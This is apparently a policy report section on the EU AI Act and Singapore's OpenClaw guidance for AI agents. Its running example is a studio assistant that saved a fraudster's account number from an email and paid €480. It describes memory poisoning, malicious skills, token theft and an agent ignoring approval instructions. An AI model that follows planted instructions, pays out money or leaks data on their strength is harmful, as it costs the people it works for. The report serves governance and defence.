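The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start on the same day, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the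 new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A new version of an agent's harness could count as a design change, but the daily changes to its memory presumably do not.

The studio's choice of product affects who supervises the companies that provide it. If the studio used Claude Duet, Anthropic would be the provider of both the model and the system, and the AI Office would normally supervise both. If it ran a Claude model in OpenClaw, the AI Office would supervise Anthropic for the model, and a national authority would supervise the harness maker. A national authority would supervise the studio in either case. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office can inspect the companies it supervises, remotely or on site.

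This division could slow an investigation, because whether an attack succeeds often depends on the combination of model and harness. Even for a product like Duet, a national authority that suspects a violation has to ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Whether the studio's assistant is high-risk

An assistant that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but in Nannini and colleagues' list of uses, an accounting agent becomes high-risk if it judges people's creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applicants is also high-risk.

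Suppose the studio advertises for a junior designer and the owner asks the assistant to rank the applications. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. The studio would then have to meet a system provider's duties, from risk management to cybersecurity. The harness maker would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

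The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 could bring many more agents under the high-risk rules. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. OpenClaw can do almost anything its owner can do on a computer, including high-risk tasks such as ranking applicants. If the draft becomes final, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) may be wrong to conclude that most agents fall outside the high-risk rules because Annex III does not list agents as a category.

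### Who answers for the memory, the skill and the token

The studio lost €480 because its assistant had saved a false account number from a fraudster's email. If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act gives no one a specific duty to prevent this. The model provider's main duties concern harm on a European scale, which is far larger than this loss.

If the assistant were high-risk, the harness maker would have to manage foreseeable risks and make the system robust against attack. The studio would have to monitor the assistant and keep its logs for six months, long enough to trace a note saved three weeks before the payment. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends that such logs record what the agent requested and what happened.

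The Act offers even less protection against a malicious skill. For a high-risk system, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and whoever supplies its tools or components. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The rule also fits components that the harness maker chose, whereas the studio's owner added the invoice skill later. The *Systematic Survey* points out that the Act also doesn't explicitly address agents that get their tools through MCP.

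In 2025 an attacker stole tokens from Drift, a website chat agent. The security duty in Article 55 of the AI Act protects the model and the computers it runs on, not customers' credentials. Article 15 would require a high-risk system to be secure, but Drift was probably not high-risk. The clearest duty the Act now imposes on an agent like Drift is to tell visitors that they are talking to an AI.

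Other EU laws fill some of these gaps. Nannini and colleagues list data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive among the other laws that agent makers must follow. To recover its €480, the studio would have to rely on laws like these or on its contracts, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not determine who compensates whom.

### Is the Act ready for agents?

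The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions and rules cover agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help decide whether it poses systemic risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, accept that the Act covers agents in principle. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), they argue that it falls short in practice in five areas:

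- **Performance.** The Act requires accuracy, but many tasks given to agents have no single correct answer.
- **Misuse.** Only model providers must specifically address misuse. System providers have general cybersecurity duties, and the attacks listed for them include data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection.
- **Privacy.** The data rules assume a fixed set of data that someone can check before release, whereas an agent keeps collecting more.
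- **Equity.** The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights leaves out many private employers, and it is a periodic exercise although an agent may change between assessments.
- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but stopping an agent does not undo a payment it has already made.

The point about misuse is slightly weaker than it looks. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, and a regulator could reasonably treat a hostile email as one. Memory poisoning fits the term "data poisoning" less well, because that term usually refers to training data.

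Nannini and colleagues partly answer this criticism. They say that lawmakers deliberately left the word "agent" out of the definitions so that the law would not need rewriting for each new design. They also expect the technical standards now in preparation to cover agents' autonomy and use of tools. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

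The Commission has since been more specific about transparency. Under its July guidelines, agents must be designed to disclose that they are AI and for whom they are acting, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The studio's assistant should therefore identify itself as an AI acting for the studio when it writes to the printer. If a maker cannot predict when its agent will meet people, it must build in disclosure wherever contact is reasonably likely. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index found no default disclosure for most of the products it covered. The requirement could therefore change a good deal, but it would not have protected the studio from any of the attacks.

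The two sides are closer than the title of Gardhouse and Oueslati's article suggests. Both think the Act applies, and the critics first ask for standards and guidance rather than a new law. They want standards to explain what human oversight, data management and robustness mean for an agent, and the AI Office to explain how far a model provider must foresee the agents that others will build and who is responsible when several agents cause harm together. The request seems justified, because an agent maker trying to comply today would have trouble answering these questions from the text of the Act.

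### The case for acting on the model

Gardhouse and colleagues give several reasons for placing controls on the model, at least against misuse. Model providers decide when a new capability becomes available and who may use it. They generally have more expertise and money than the companies that build on their models. Some safeguards, such as preventing a model from generating prohibited content, work better when they are built into the model than when each agent maker has to build its own overlapping filters.

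This approach is also more practical, because a regulator can closely question the few companies that train the leading models but can't inspect millions of agent installations. Microsoft's register alone lists more than 50 million agents. Improving a model also helps owners who would never change a security setting. The improvement can be large, as the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenClaw experiment showed.

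A weakness in a popular model reaches every agent that uses it, and the model's provider cannot foresee every harness, tool and permission that others will combine with it. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore conclude that risk management for agents has to continue after release.

### The case for acting on the deployment

Oswal and Cadeddu make the opposite case most directly. They argue that even a perfectly aligned agent, whose model reliably aims at what its owner wants, still needs limits on its authority, because whoever deploys the agent decides what it can access. For example, when the studio's assistant paid out the €480, it was trying to pay the printer, as the owner wanted, and a better-aligned model could have made the same payment.

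This is why their system checks each action separately. A rule that lets the assistant contact the payment service is too coarse, because the amount and the payee are what matter. They consider checks that run inside the agent's own program the weakest kind, since a single failure can disable both the agent and its safeguard. Nannini and colleagues likewise want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the model.

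Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that such checks slow every action a little, require an extra program to run alongside each agent, and stop the agents from acting if the checking service fails.

Gardhouse and colleagues add a legal argument for controls on deployment. Deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, so they may have the greatest ability to control it, but the Act imposes comparatively light obligations on them. That seems a mistake for large companies, but less clearly so for the studio, whose owner can limit a token but can hardly audit a harness. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that software makers have sometimes pushed risks onto users who could do little about them.

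Much of this disagreement depends on who the attacker is. If a fraudster deceives the studio's assistant, the owner has good reason to limit what the assistant can do. But a criminal who runs their own agent to break into companies will leave such limits out. Safeguards in the model, or on access to it, may then be the only remaining controls on the agent, although the victims can defend their own systems.

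### What controls on the model can reach

Under the Code of Practice, a model provider can reduce misuse through measures such as curating the training data, fine-tuning the model's behaviour, restricting access and releasing the model in stages, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Restricting access can keep a new model away from criminals without requiring the owners of existing agents to do anything.

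But it does not affect models that are already available, and it does not bind the provider's competitors. It also puts honest owners who have to wait for a new model at a disadvantage, because newer models have tended to resist prompt injection better.

Restricting access also works only while the provider controls the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's filters, which is one reason to protect models from theft. If a developer publishes the weights, any lasting safeguard has to be built into them.

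One such safeguard is to leave dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of the training data. This affects every copy of the model, which no setting in a harness could do. But someone with the weights could train the model further on the missing material. The safeguard is also unlikely to help the studio, because an assistant can accept a false account number without knowing anything about hacking.

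The AI Act leaves much of the choice between these measures to the provider, although the Code of Practice names cyberattacks as one of four systemic risks that providers must always consider. Outside evaluations take place only at set intervals, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these evaluations will detect misuse spread over a long time, for example through a series of tasks that each look harmless.

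### Singapore's advice to owners

Singapore addressed OpenClaw more directly. On 14 May 2026, about six months after the first version appeared, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidance for the people and companies that run OpenClaw. The guidance, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), draws on IMDA's general framework for agents and on the experience of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

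Under the guidance, the studio's owner should not have used OpenClaw for this job. It advises individuals to keep the open-source version away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, and companies to keep it out of critical systems. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, and running them on a separate device where possible. A person should approve payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and the system should enforce this, because a model may ignore or "forget" an instruction to ask for approval.

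IMDA also has advice for each of the three problems that the AI Act mostly leaves open.

| Problem | Advice | Difficulty for the studio |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Let the agent retrieve data only from trusted sources; after an attack, rebuild it from a clean copy and check its long-term memory | Invoices come from outside, and a clean copy may lack recent notes |
| Malicious skill | Use skills with public code, a known publisher or a verifiable origin; avoid those that ask for more access than they need | The owner has to judge what a skill needs |
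| Stolen token | Give the agent its own accounts and only placeholder tokens, which a separate program replaces with real ones for each request | Somebody has to set up and maintain that program |

IMDA's advice on memory is the least detailed. It explains the danger well, using an example of two notes that look harmless separately. One is an instruction to gather all financial data in one place, and the other is an instruction to copy any such collection to an outside backup. An agent that follows both leaks the data. But the guidance does not recommend approving individual notes or labelling them with their source, although Zhan and colleagues found that labels sharply reduced unauthorised actions.

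IMDA gives more practical advice on checking that the controls work. It suggests asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do, such as opening a forbidden file, and checking that it fails. To test approvals, an owner can tell the agent to "clean up the folder" and see whether it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. IMDA also warns that OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart, which would make an attack much harder to trace.

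The owner of a small studio could follow some of this advice in an afternoon, but the separate program for tokens probably requires a specialist. Nobody checks whether owners follow the guidance, and many will never read it. Harness makers could apply the advice for those owners by building it into the default settings. IMDA describes OpenClaw's defaults as permissive, and a law that required safer ones would protect the studio without its owner needing to be a security expert.
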